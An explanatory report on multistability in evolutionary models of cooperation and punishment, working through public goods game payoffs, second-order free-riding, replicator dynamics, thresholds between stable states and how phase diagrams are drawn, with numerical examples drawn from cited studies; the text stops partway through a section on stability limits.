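# Multistability and discontinuous transitions in models of cooperation and punishment: drawing, testing and interpreting phase diagrams

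## The public goods game, punishment and the replicator equation

In models of cooperation and punishment, multistability means that a population with fixed payoffs can settle into more than one lasting pattern of behaviour. Depending on its starting state, nearly everyone may end up paying into a common project under the threat of fines, or nearly everyone may end up free-riding. Researchers summarise such models in phase diagrams, which map the outcome against quantities such as the size of the fine. Much of the work is finding out whether the outcome changes gradually or jumps as these quantities vary.

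The models belong to evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s. Each player follows a strategy rather than reasoning out a best move, and earns a payoff that depends on the strategies of the players it meets. Strategies with higher payoffs spread. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In the biological interpretation, types with higher payoffs have more offspring, and in the cultural one, people imitate those who do better. Models of fines and norms mostly use the cultural interpretation.

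### One round of the game

*The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) gives an example. An experimenter hands ten dollars to each of six strangers, who may put some or all of it into a common pool. The experimenter then triples the pool and splits it equally among all six, whether or not they paid in. If everyone pays in everything, each ends up with thirty dollars.

If a player and the other five all contribute their ten dollars, the pool of 60 dollars becomes 180 and she gets 30. If only she withholds, the pool of 50 becomes 150, and her share of 25 plus the ten she kept gives her 35. If the other five contribute nothing, she ends up with 5 dollars by contributing and 10 by withholding. She gains five dollars by withholding however many others contribute, because each dollar she contributes returns only fifty cents to her.

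Each contributor puts c into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all N group members. A contribution of c returns rc/N to the person who made it, so withholding it gains that person c(1 − r/N), which is positive whenever r < N. The group as a whole gains from contributions whenever r > 1. The game is therefore a social dilemma when 1 < r < N, because everyone would be better off if all contributed than if none did, but each person is better off not contributing.

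A defector earns ten dollars more than a contributor in the same group, since both get the same share and only the contributor paid. The five-dollar figure is what a player gains by defecting instead of contributing while the others' choices stay the same. The models below use this smaller figure because, in a large population with randomly formed groups, the average defector and the average contributor face the same mix of co-players and differ systematically only in their own choice.

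Hauert and colleagues note that many real players contribute at first and that contributions decline over repeated rounds. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on 360 versions of the game played by 7,100 people. In the first wave, players contributed 73% of their endowment on average even where nobody could punish. Some of those versions let players chat, which the textbook game does not. The prediction of universal free-riding describes where payoff-driven copying leads in the long run, but it is a poor forecast of what a group does in its first rounds.

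### Peer punishment and its own free-riders

Peer punishment adds a second stage after the game, in which each punisher fines each defector in the group. Each fine takes β from the defector and costs the punisher γ. The example here keeps the six players and the ten dollars and sets β at 3 dollars and γ at 1 dollar. The group contains four punishers, one player who contributes but does not punish, and one defector.

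| Player | Money kept | Share of the pool | Fines or punishing costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 10 | 25 | −12 | 23 |
| Each punisher | 0 | 25 | −1 | 24 |
| Contributor who does not punish | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The defector would have had 30 dollars instead of 23 if she had contributed. Withholding gains her five dollars before fines, and each punisher fines her three, so two punishers would have been enough to make contributing the better choice. With only one, she would have earned more by defecting, 32 dollars against 30.

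In the bottom row of the table, the player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others earns most. Economists call this player a second-order free-rider. Punishment costs the person who carries it out and benefits everybody, so the sanctioning system is itself a public good, as Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) point out in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. If players copy whoever earns more, punishers turn into second-order free-riders and the fines that held defectors back fade away. Fining second-order free-riders as well creates the same problem, because players earn more by leaving those fines to others. Also, when everyone contributes, nobody has reason to punish, so an observer cannot tell a punisher from a second-order free-rider. The number of punishers can then drift down by chance until defectors can return safely.

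Players choose whether to contribute and whether to punish, which gives four strategies. Punishers do both, second-order free-riders only contribute, and plain defectors do neither. Players using the fourth strategy contribute nothing but pay to punish. Hauert and colleagues call this strategy "paradoxical". It is one form of what other papers call antisocial punishment, a label that also covers defectors who fine contributors.

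In pool punishment, players pay into a punishment fund before the game instead of paying to punish others afterwards, and the fund fines those who don't contribute to the public good. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying towards a police force, whereas peer punishers take the law into their own hands. The fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish. If all six players in the example contribute and one has also paid a dollar into the fund, she ends with 29 dollars and the others with 30. A peer punisher in the same group would end with 30. But the fund makes second-order free-riders visible, because anyone can see who did not pay into it.

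In simulations by Sigmund and colleagues, peer punishers beat pool punishers as long as nobody fined second-order free-riders. When punishers fined second-order free-riders too, pool punishment won and average income fell. Both results depended on players being free to opt out of the game, because when participation was compulsory, free-riders took over in the long run under either system.

Punishment lowers the income of both the punisher and the punished, so more cooperation does not always mean more wealth. Alsobay and colleagues found that allowing peer punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is a group in which nobody contributes and 1 is a group in which everybody does. The effect on earnings varied widely in their first wave, from a 44% loss in some settings to a 43% gain in others.

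Papers define the fine differently, so anyone comparing models has to check which definition each one uses. Hauert and colleagues use the per-act β and γ of the example above, as does *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), which also requires β > γ. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, divide both by the number of co-players, so β is the fine a defector would pay if all her co-players were punishers. With their groups of five, β = 1 means a fine of 0.25 from each punisher. Sigmund and colleagues change the pool instead, sharing each contribution among only the other N − 1 players. A contributor therefore gets nothing back from her own money, and she gains the whole of c by withholding it.

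### The replicator equation

To turn payoffs into a forecast, modellers need a rule for how the mix of strategies changes. The usual one is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. For a population with n strategies it reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. Fᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i, which depends on the current mix of strategies. F̄ = x₁F₁ + … + xₙFₙ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above this average and shrinks if it is below. The factor xᵢ makes growth proportional to the share already playing the strategy, as one would expect if newcomers copy existing players. A strategy with no players therefore stays at zero, however high its payoff would be.

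The six-player example shows the terms at work. Suppose 50% of a large population are punishers, 20% are second-order free-riders and 30% are defectors. Each co-player who contributes adds five dollars to everybody's share, and on average 3.5 of one's five co-players do so, which makes 17.50 dollars. (The ten-dollar endowment is the same for all and drops out.)

- A defector meets 2.5 punishers on average, pays 7.50 in fines and ends with 10.
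- A second-order free-rider bears the five-dollar net cost of contributing and ends with 12.50.
- A punisher bears that cost too, pays another 1.50 for punishing, and ends with 11.

The population average is 0.5 × 11 + 0.2 × 12.50 + 0.3 × 10 = 11. This equals the punishers' payoff, so their share is not changing at that moment. The defectors' share falls at a rate of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the second-order free-riders' share rises at 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The punishers alone are driving out the defectors, but the second-order free-riders gain all the share that the defectors lose.

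With only two strategies, A and B, the equation becomes much simpler. Let x be the share of A, so that 1 − x is the share of B, and write a and b for their average payoffs. The population average is xa + (1 − x)b. Subtracting it from a leaves (1 − x)a − (1 − x)b, or (1 − x)(a − b). Putting that into the general equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(a − b).

The factor x(1 − x) is never negative, so the sign of the payoff difference determines which way the population moves. In the public goods game without punishment, contributors earn c(1 − r/N) less than defectors at every x, so they die out if the population starts with any defectors.

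### The learning rule behind it

The replicator equation follows from a simple imitation rule. Occasionally, a player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random. If the other earned more, the player copies that strategy with a probability proportional to the difference; otherwise the player keeps their current strategy. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof, the core of which takes only a paragraph.

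The picker plays B and the model plays A with probability x(1 − x), and the reverse is equally likely. In either case the picker switches only if the model earned more, with probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the largest gap the game allows. Gaps in A's favour move players towards A, and gaps in B's favour move them towards B. If the first are counted as positive and the second as negative, the average gap is a − b, the difference between the average payoffs. The net flow towards A is therefore x(1 − x)(a − b) divided by the largest gap, and this division changes only the speed.

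Players therefore need not know anyone's average payoff. Each can go by the result of a single game, because luck averages out in a very large population. The probability has to be *proportional* to the gap because, with a curved function, the pluses and minuses no longer add up to a − b. Other learning rules give different equations, and some of them change which outcome the population reaches.

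Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, list four assumptions behind the replicator equation. First, a strategy's growth rate is proportional to the difference between its payoff and the population average. Second, the population is infinitely large, or in practice large enough for chance effects to cancel out. Third, the population is well-mixed, meaning that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, which fails when people deal mainly with their neighbours. Fourth, there is no mutation, the random switching of strategies that would bring extinct ones back. Few real communities meet all four assumptions. Researchers keep using the equation because they can often solve it exactly, and recent work on peer punishment still uses it, such as *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025).

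### Valleys, ridges and where a population ends up

The position of a ball on a line from 0 to 1 can represent the share of punishers in a population that otherwise consists of defectors. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls in the direction the replicator equation moves the population. The course notes *Section 2.6* add the condition that the ball in this kind of picture must roll without momentum, as if through honey. Otherwise it would overshoot and swing back and forth, which the two-strategy equation does not allow.

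With the payoffs used above, the population has two stable states, one with no punishers and one with only punishers. When 60% of the population are punishers, they earn two dollars more than defectors on average, and their share grows towards 1. When 40% are, they earn two dollars less, and their share falls towards 0. The unstable equilibrium between the two states is at one half for these payoffs, and a short formula gives its position for any others.

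The bottom of each valley is a stable state because the ball rolls back after a small push. The top of the ridge is the threshold, x*. A ball placed exactly there would stay, but the slightest push sends it down one side. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the ball ends in that valley. In this example each basin covers half the line, and the population is bistable. Traulsen and Hauert list the other shapes that two-strategy games between pairs of players can produce. The ground may slope one way throughout, as it does in the public goods game without punishment, have a single valley in the middle where both strategies persist, or be flat. With three strategies the line becomes a triangle and the basins become areas. With four it becomes a tetrahedron and the basins become volumes.

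### Words borrowed from physics

"Phase" and "transition" come from the study of matter, where water turns to ice at a certain temperature. In these models a phase is the strategy or mix of strategies that ends up dominant, and a phase diagram shows which phase is found at each pair of parameter values. The simplest diagram has only one parameter. In *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, Hintze and Adami (2012) draw the public goods game without punishment as a single line of values of r, with free-riding below r = N and cooperation above it. In the six-player game, contributors earn about 17 cents less than defectors at r = 5.9 and die out, but they earn about 17 cents more at r = 6.1 and take over. Physicists call such a jump discontinuous or first-order, and a gradual change continuous or second-order. This meaning of "second-order" is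 unrelated to second-order free-riders.

Perc and colleagues and Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, spell out most of the correspondence:

| In physics | In models of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Solid, liquid or gas | The dominant strategy or mix |
| Order parameter, such as the magnetization of a crystal | Share of a strategy, or cooperators' share minus defectors' share |
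| Control parameter, such as pressure | r, β or γ |
| Magnetic field that lines up the atoms | Punishment |
| Temperature | Randomness in whom players copy |
| Water that stays liquid below freezing point | A population that keeps its old behaviour after another would do better |

The analogy fails in one way that matters for reading the diagrams. A physical system settles into the state of lowest total energy, but populations of imitators do not look for the best collective state, so a state can be stable and bad for everyone in it. Adami and Hintze tested the equivalent of minimising energy by letting a line of players, who played in groups of three, maximise its total payoff. Cooperation took over at r = 1. When a single player's payoff decided instead, the switch came at r = 3, the group size, and simulations with 1,024 players gave the same result.

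The phase labelled on a phase diagram may not be the only stable one. Perc and colleagues point out that several solutions can each be stable on their own at the same parameter values, and that their diagrams show the one that wins when the solutions compete for space. The bistable example above has no neighbours and no competition for space, so the payoffs alone do not determine which phase to label.

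## Finding the stable states and seeing why there are several

With only two strategies, the payoff difference between them at each mix determines the stable states. A mix where both earn the same is an equilibrium. It is stable if a strategy that gains a little share then earns less than the other, and a threshold if that strategy then earns more. Without punishment, contributors earn less than defectors at every mix, so only the all-defector state is stable. Punishment makes the payoff difference depend on how many punishers there are.

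### Punishers against defectors

Let x be the share of punishers, who contribute and fine every defector in their group, and let everyone else be a plain defector. Each player has N − 1 randomly chosen co-players, of whom (N − 1)x are punishers on average and (N − 1)(1 − x) are defectors. Both types get the same average income from their co-players' contributions, so this income cancels out of the comparison. Three amounts remain:

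- Contributing costs a punisher a net c(1 − r/N).
- Fining costs her γ per defector, or (N − 1)γ(1 − x) on average.
- A defector loses β to each punisher, or (N − 1)βx on average.

The punishers' payoff minus the defectors' payoff is therefore

(N − 1)βx − (N − 1)γ(1 − x) − c(1 − r/N) = Ax − B,

with A = (N − 1)(β + γ) and B = c(1 − r/N) + γ(N − 1). The difference is zero at x* = B/A. Punishers earn less than defectors below x* and more above it, so x* is the threshold. In the six-player example with ten-dollar contributions, A is 20 and B is 10, which puts the ridge at one half.

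A smaller example, with groups of N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.2, is easier to vary. The net cost of contributing is 0.4, and a punisher among four defectors pays 0.8 to fine them all, so B = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. A is 4(β + 0.2), where β is the fine.

| Fine β | A | Threshold x* | Stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.2 (out of range) | All defectors |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | All defectors |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | All defectors, all punishers |
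| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3/7, about 0.43 | All defectors, all punishers |
| 10 | 40.8 | 0.03 | All defectors, all punishers |

The all-punisher state is stable when x* is below 1, which means (N − 1)β > c(1 − r/N). Here that requires a fine above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, a lone defector among punishers pays four fines of 0.1 and saves 0.4, so she breaks even. If the group had a second defector, she would pay only three fines and come out ahead. The punishing cost γ does not appear in this condition, because punishers who meet no defectors pay nothing, but it does raise the threshold x*. With β = 0.4, x* is 0.25 at γ = 0, 0.5 at γ = 0.2 and about 0.79 at γ = 1.

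There are two stable states because each strategy does better the more common it is. With β = 0.4 and 25% punishers, a defector loses 0.4 in fines on average, while a punisher spends 0.6 on fining and 0.4 on contributing, so the punisher is 0.6 behind. With 75% punishers, the defector loses 1.2 in fines and the punisher spends only 0.2 on fining, so the punisher is 0.6 ahead. Two thirds of this change comes from the higher fines and one third from having fewer defectors to punish.

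The last row of the table shows that even an enormous fine leaves the all-defector state stable. At x = 0 the payoff difference is −B, which does not depend on β. A lone punisher may impose ruinous fines on the four defectors in her group, but in a very large population they are a negligible fraction of all defectors, so the average defector pays no fine. A heavier fine moves the threshold closer to zero without reaching it, so a small group of punishers may tip the population, but a single punisher cannot.

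The all-defector state becomes unstable when r exceeds N(1 + γ(N − 1)/c), which is 9 in this example, because B then turns negative. Between r = 5 and r = 9, a contributor gets back more than she puts in even without fines, but punishers still cannot invade because the first one would spend more on fining defectors than she gains by contributing. This happens only because the model has no strategy that contributes without punishing.

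Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, start from the same two-strategy game before they split the population into two camps that fine only each other's defectors. For groups of five with r = 4, a contribution of 1, a fine of 0.8 and a punishing cost of 0.1, they report a threshold of 1/6. The formula above gives the same value, since B = 0.6 and A = 3.6. They write γ for the fine and λ for the cost. In a slip that does not affect their threshold, they state the slope of the payoff difference as N − 1 times the fine alone, although their own payoffs give N − 1 times the sum of fine and cost.

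### When some contributors do not punish

The two-strategy model leaves out second-order free-riders. Hauert and colleagues analyse the game with all four strategies, including the paradoxical strategy of defecting but fining other defectors. Let P be the share of the population that punishes, whether or not it contributes, and D the share that does not contribute. Let G be the average income from co-players' contributions, which is the same for all four strategies.

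| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Punisher | G − c(1 − r/N) − (N − 1)γD |
| Paradoxical player | G − (N − 1)βP − (N − 1)γD |
| Plain defector | G − (N − 1)βP |
| Second-order free-rider | G − c(1 − r/N) |

Every player decides separately whether to contribute and whether to punish. Contributing gives the higher payoff if the expected fines, (N − 1)βP, are larger than the net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/N). Punishing never raises a player's payoff, because it costs (N − 1)γD whether or not the player contributes. This cost is zero only when everybody contributes.

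Because of this separation, the payoffs of punishers and plain defectors add up to the same total as the payoffs of the other two strategies. Under the replicator equation, the share of punishers times the share of plain defectors, divided by the product of the other two shares, therefore stays constant. A population in the four-strategy tetrahedron remains on one curved surface, so Hauert and colleagues can draw the whole dynamics in two dimensions. Their diagrams show the surface on which the ratio is 1, where contributors and defectors are equally likely to punish.

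A population of one type is unstable if a single newcomer of another type would earn more than the residents. Hauert and colleagues use N = 5, r = 1.5, c = 4, γ = 1 and β = 2, which makes the net cost of contributing 2.8 and the expected fine 8P.

Among plain defectors, a newcomer who contributes loses 2.8, one who punishes loses 4, and one who does both loses 6.8, so the all-defector state is stable. Among paradoxical players, everyone loses 8 in fines and 4 for fining the others, so newcomers of any other type do better. Among second-order free-riders, a defector saves 2.8 and isn't fined, so she spreads. Among punishers, a defector saves 2.8 but loses 8 in fines, so she dies out. A second-order free-rider among punishers earns the same as they do, so selection neither favors nor opposes her.

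Any mix of punishers and second-order free-riders is also an equilibrium, because D is zero and both types earn the same as long as nobody defects. These mixes form a line that runs from all punishers to all second-order free-riders. Mixes with more punishers are better protected against defectors. A defector saves 2.8 but pays 4.8 in fines when 60% of the population are punishers, and only 1.6 when 20% are. She breaks even at 2.8/8, or 35% punishers, a mix that Hauert and colleagues call Q. Defectors die out if there are more punishers than at Q and spread if there are fewer.

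The 35% is lower than the threshold in the two-strategy model, which is 6.8/12, or 57%, for the same parameter values. At Q hardly anyone defects, so punishing costs almost nothing and only the fines matter. Punishers who have to displace an established population of defectors also bear the cost of fining them.

A population can stay on the protected part of the line for a long time, but nothing holds it in place there. Chance copying can raise or lower the share of punishers. Failed invasions by defectors only lower it, because punishers pay to fine the defectors while second-order free-riders do not. The payoffs imply that roughly 25 to 30 failed invasions would reduce punishers from 60% to 35% of the population, if defectors arrive at a share of 1% each time and die out before the next arrivals. Each invasion lowers the punishers' share by more the closer the population is to Q.

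Past Q, defectors earn more than second-order free-riders and punishers earn the least, so the punishers' share keeps falling until everyone defects. The line is therefore stable against a single small disturbance but not against a long series of them, and Hauert and colleagues conclude that random shocks lead to the all-defector state in the long run.

Larger groups delay the collapse. In groups of ten, with the other numbers unchanged, Q is at 19% punishers because each defector meets more people who might fine her. Hauert (2005), in *Reward & Punishment*, an online tutorial with simulations, notes that such a population may stay cooperative longer before a shock carries it past Q.

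Even this temporary refuge depends on how players learn. Hauert and colleagues tried two other learning rules on the game without paradoxical players. Under one, players always copy a more successful player, however small the gap, and under the other, they switch to whichever strategy is best against the current population. With either rule, every mix that contained all three remaining strategies went straight to all defectors. Under proportional copying, a tiny advantage for second-order free-riders changes the population only slowly. If players copy any advantage at full speed, punishers keep disappearing just as quickly while the last defectors are dying out, and the defectors return once the punishers have gone.

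### How a few opportunists protect the punishers

Hauert and colleagues then let players occasionally find out what kind of co-players they have, an idea that goes back to *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001). A contributor who learns that none of her co-players punishes withholds her contribution with a small probability. The paper writes this probability as μ, but this report uses ε because μ usually means the mutation rate.

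Opportunism gives punishers an advantage over second-order free-riders, because one punisher in a group is enough to keep the opportunists contributing. If a second-order free-rider takes the punisher's place, the opportunists sometimes withhold their contributions. With the numbers above, each co-player's contribution adds rc/N = 1.2 to her payoff. A given co-player withholds it with probability ε if the three bystanders are also non-punishers. If nobody is a defector by conviction and s is the share of second-order free-riders, this condition holds with probability s³. With four co-players, the punishers' advantage is therefore 4.8εs³, or 0.12 if ε is 0.2 and half the population are second-order free-riders.

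That advantage is small, but it decides the direction because nothing opposed drift along the line of cooperative mixes before. The line is no longer a set of equilibria, and the population moves along it towards all punishers. There are now exactly two stable states, all punishers and all defectors, and almost every starting mix leads to one of them. The boundary between their basins passes through an unstable mix near Q. Solving the paper's equations for ε = 0.2 puts this mix at about 34% players who punish and 6.6% who do not contribute. As ε shrinks to zero, the mix merges with Q. In the paper's simulations, the basin of the all-punisher state could be substantial even for very small ε.

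The pull towards all punishers is weak, and it weakens further as the population approaches that state. When second-order free-riders are down to 10%, their disadvantage at ε = 0.2 is only about 0.001. Punishers pay 4D for fining, where D is the share of defectors, so second-order free-riders come out ahead again if more than about 0.025% of the population defects. Real populations always contain a few defectors. If they make up a steady 1%, punishers and second-order free-riders earn the same when about a third of the population are second-order free-riders, which leaves enough punishers to keep defectors rare. With ε = 0.02 instead, the payoffs would balance only when three quarters were second-order free-riders, and defectors would take over well before that. Cooperation survives only if the steady share of defectors stays below roughly a third of ε, so a weak reputation effect can be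 enough when defectors are rare.

Larger groups let more starting points lead to the all-punisher state, but they make the approach to it slower and easier to disturb. Hauert and colleagues found that this state's basin is larger in groups of ten than in groups of five. However, in a group of ten, opportunists act only if all eight bystanders are non-punishers, so the advantage of 0.12 in the earlier case falls to about 0.004.

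Hauert also describes the opposite kind of opportunism, in which defectors contribute when they learn that a co-player punishes, but this has much less effect. The learning rule has a large effect, as it did without reputation. The all-punisher state keeps a basin of attraction under all three rules, but Hauert and colleagues found that the basin was largest under proportional copying and smallest when players switched straight to the best reply.

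### Fining those who do not punish

A more direct remedy is to fine second-order free-riders too. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, study a punishment fund that does this in very large groups. The fund operates only if a minimum share of the group pays into it, and above that minimum the payers split a fixed cost. It fines defectors the full amount and second-order free-riders a fraction of it.

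Suppose contributing costs 1, none of which returns to the contributor, and the fund needs 40% of the group to pay 0.5 each. If everyone pays, the cost falls to 0.2 each. The all-punisher state is stable if the fine on second-order free-riders is above 0.2 and the fine on defectors is above 1.2. Second-order free-riders now earn strictly less than punishers even if nobody defects, so the population cannot drift along a line of equally good mixes. The all-defector state is always stable too, as it was under peer punishment. In a mix of just punishers and defectors, a fine of 1.25 puts the threshold at 80% punishers, and a fine of 2 lowers it to 40%. No fine can lower it further, because the fund cannot fine anyone when fewer than 40% pay. Under peer punishment, the threshold could be made arbitrarily close to zero.

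None of these conditions requires the enforced behaviour to benefit anyone. In the two-strategy formula, the multiplication factor r appears only in the net cost c(1 − r/N). Setting r to zero means that contributions produce nothing, and in the small example with N = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.2 it raises B from 1.2 to 1.8. With a fine of 0.5, the threshold rises from 43% to 64%, and above it the population still ends up with everyone contributing 1 and nobody benefiting. No individual gains by stopping, because she would save 1 but receive four fines of 0.5.

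Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, concluded more generally that "moralistic" players can stabilise any behaviour that costs the individual something, whether or not the group benefits. These players follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it and punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose everyone in a group of five is a moralist, and one player breaks the rule by mistake. Another player who doesn't punish the mistake saves 0.2, but at least three others then punish her, each reducing her payoff by 0.5. She loses at least 1.5 in all, so she does better by punishing. This comparison doesn't depend on the value of the rule, which could prescribe sharing food or wearing a particular hat.

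The argument requires fines larger than what a player saves by breaking the rule or by not punishing. People must also be able to see who failed to punish, which is much harder than seeing who failed to contribute. Someone must break the rule now and then, because otherwise moralists and lenient followers of the rule would behave identically and the population could drift, as it does along the line in the four-strategy game. Finally, moralists must already be common. A lone moralist among people who ignore the rule would have to punish everybody, so the argument explains how a norm persists but not how it became common. Boyd and Richerson did find that punishers can spread when rare if a single punisher gains more from the cooperation she extracts than she spends on fining, but second-order free-riders then keep the punishers' share modest.

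The most contested condition is that the duty to punish has no last level. If players punish rule-breakers and anyone who fails to punish them, but not those who let these non-punishers off, the same free-riding reappears one level up. Boyd himself later had doubts about this condition. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) call the infinite regress logically sound but say "it seems like a mathematical trick", and ask whether people really punish offences so many steps removed from the original one.

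Their alternative needs only a finite number of rounds of punishment and a slight tendency to copy whatever most people do. In their model, the change in a behaviour's share depends on both its payoff and whether it is in the majority, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the majority counts. Without punishment, this weight would have to be above one half to sustain cooperation. Henrich and Boyd reject so large a weight because no new practice could spread in such a population. With one round of punishment, a much smaller weight is enough. When nearly everyone contributes and punishes, a player who does not punish avoids the cost of punishing only on the rare occasions when someone has defected by mistake. The weight needed is then roughly the error rate times the ratio of punishing cost to fine. With errors in 2% of cases, a cost of 0.2 and a fine of 0.5, it is 0.008.

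Each further round of punishment is needed only after another mistake, so the saving from not punishing shrinks from round to round. Any tendency to follow the majority, however weak, therefore outweighs the saving at some round. Once punishing is stable at that round, players in the round before it have a reason to punish, and so on back to the original contribution. But if most people do not punish, following the majority favours not punishing, so the model still has several stable states.

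A 2017 experiment, *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, supports the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title. Participants played a public goods game in which contributing lowered the income of the contributor and of the whole group. They contributed more when they could fine each other, and so ended up poorer. Most participants in a second experiment still considered it socially inappropriate not to contribute. The players were therefore probably enforcing a norm they had brought with them from situations where contributing helps. The experiment shows that fines can sustain a harmful behaviour, but it did not test whether people punish those who fail to punish.

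In the reputation effect that Hauert and colleagues studied, a punisher gains because opportunists keep contributing in her presence, and each contribution is worth rc/N to her. If r is zero, she gains nothing and the population drifts again. A reputation for punishing can therefore protect only norms that benefit the punisher, and it protects them better the more they benefit her. Fines on non-punishers can also protect norms that don't benefit the punisher. Models with antisocial punishment take this further, for instance by giving defectors their own punishment fund.

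### Returns that rise faster than contributions

Multistability can arise without punishment. It requires one strategy's payoff advantage to rise from negative to positive as its share grows, and the public good itself can produce this effect. In the standard game, each contribution adds the same amount to the pool, but a half-built dam holds back no water, and many goods cost less per unit as output grows.

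Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, let each further contribution add δ times as much as the one before. The factor r now describes only the first contribution. With N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and δ = 1.2, a player gets back the following amount of her own contribution, depending on how many of her co-players contribute:

| Co-players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
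|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to her | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.24 |

A player gains by contributing if at least three of the others in her group do, and loses otherwise. In randomly formed groups, contributors' payoff minus defectors' payoff is 0.6(1 + 0.2x)⁴ − 1, where x is now the share of contributors. This difference is zero at x* = 0.68. A population that starts with more than 68% contributors ends in full contribution, and one that starts with fewer ends in general free-riding, even though there are no fines. With δ = 1, the same players would always end up free-riding.

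Llabrés and colleagues derive the stability limits for any N and δ. The all-defector state is stable for r below N, as in the standard game, because no earlier contributions increase the value of the first one. Full contribution is stable for r above N/δ^(N−1). In the example this limit is 2.41, so both states are stable for r between 2.41 and 5. At δ = 1 the two limits coincide and the range of bistability disappears. If δ is below 1, each contribution adds less than the one before, and the limit for full contribution is above N. For r between the two limits, neither uniform state is stable, and contributors and defectors coexist in a stable mix. Simulations with 12,000 players agreed closely with these results.

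In the example, five contributors turn 5 into 22.3, so each contribution is multiplied by about 4.5 on average. Full contribution is stable even though this is below the group size of 5, which would make it unstable in the standard game. It is stable because the last contribution adds the most to the pool, so a player who withdraws removes more than the average contribution adds.

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* includes a more extreme case. Contributions are multiplied by 1.1 in groups of five, unless all five members contribute, in which case they are multiplied by a larger factor R. A player whose four co-players contribute 1 each gets R − 1 if she also contributes and 0.88 if she does not. Full contribution is therefore stable for any R above 1.88, and so is general free-riding. At R = 3, the threshold between the two states is as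 high as 80% contributors, because the larger factor applies only when a randomly formed group consists entirely of contributors. Contributors need a much larger R to prevail in the long run. For a population of 100 with rare mutations and weak selection, the paper finds that they become the more common type only if R is above 5.2.

Neither stable state has to consist only of contributors or only of non-contributors. Llabrés and colleagues let people play in groups of two sizes, where each extra contribution adds less than the last in one size and more than the last in the other. Suppose that three quarters of the games are between two players, where the second contribution adds half as much as the first. The rest are between three players, where each contribution adds 1.8 times as much as the one before. As contributors become more common, the payoff advantage of contributing falls in the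 two-player games and rises in the three-player games. Averaged over all games, it first falls and then rises. If it drops below zero in between, the population has an extra stable state.

This happens for r = 2.22 in both kinds of game. The payoff difference is zero at 18% contributors and again at 84%. The mix at 18% is stable because contributors lose their advantage if they become more common. The all-defector state is unstable because a first contributor gains slightly from the two-player games. The mix at 84% is the threshold. A population that starts above it ends with everyone contributing, and one that starts below it settles at 18%.

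## Drawing a phase diagram and reading what its lines mean

A phase diagram summarizes many runs of a model in one picture. To draw one, a modeller picks two parameters to vary, fixes the rest and chooses a starting mix of strategies. The modeller then runs the model from that mix at each point on a grid of the two parameters until the strategies' shares stop changing. Finally, the modeller labels each point with the strategy or mix that dominates at the end and draws lines to separate neighbouring points with different labels.

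The game between punishers and defectors can be solved by hand. In this example, groups have five members, c = 1 and γ = 0.2, r and the fine β vary, and every run starts with half the population punishing. The population ends up all punishers if the threshold x* is below one half, and all defectors if x* is above one half.

| Fine β | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | P | P | P | P |
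| 0.52 | D* | P | P | P |
| 0.42 | D* | D* | P | P |
| 0.32 | D* | D* | D* | P |
| 0.22 | D* | D* | D* | D* |
| 0.12 | D | D | D* | D* |

P marks points where punishers take over, and D marks points where defectors do. An asterisk means that defectors take over although a population of punishers would also be stable. The usual phase diagram would omit the asterisks and show two regions separated by a diagonal line. But 22 of the 24 points have two stable states, because this is true of both the points with an asterisk and the P points, where the all-defector state is also stable.

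A phase diagram can be wrong if the runs behind it stop too early or its grid is too coarse. At r = 3 and β = 0.4, a few defectors among punishers die out at a rate of 1.2 per unit of time, but at β = 0.11 the rate is 0.04, so the same run needs thirty times as long. A coarse grid can miss a whole phase. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, studied groups in which some contributors pay extra to protect everyone against a shared loss, and varied how much of the risk the protection removes. With a large loss, a stable mix of protectors and defectors existed when protection removed about 32% of the risk and again from about 59%, but not in between. The strip near 32% was half a percentage point wide, so a grid with steps of five points would have missed it.

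### The stability limit and the line for a given start

At r = 3, the all-punisher state becomes stable at a fine of β = 0.1, but a population that starts half and half reaches it only above β = 0.4. The lower value is a stability limit that depends only on the payoffs, while the higher one also depends on the starting mix. At β = 0.4, the threshold between basins of attraction crosses one half, so above that fine a half-and-half population starts in the basin of the all-punisher state.

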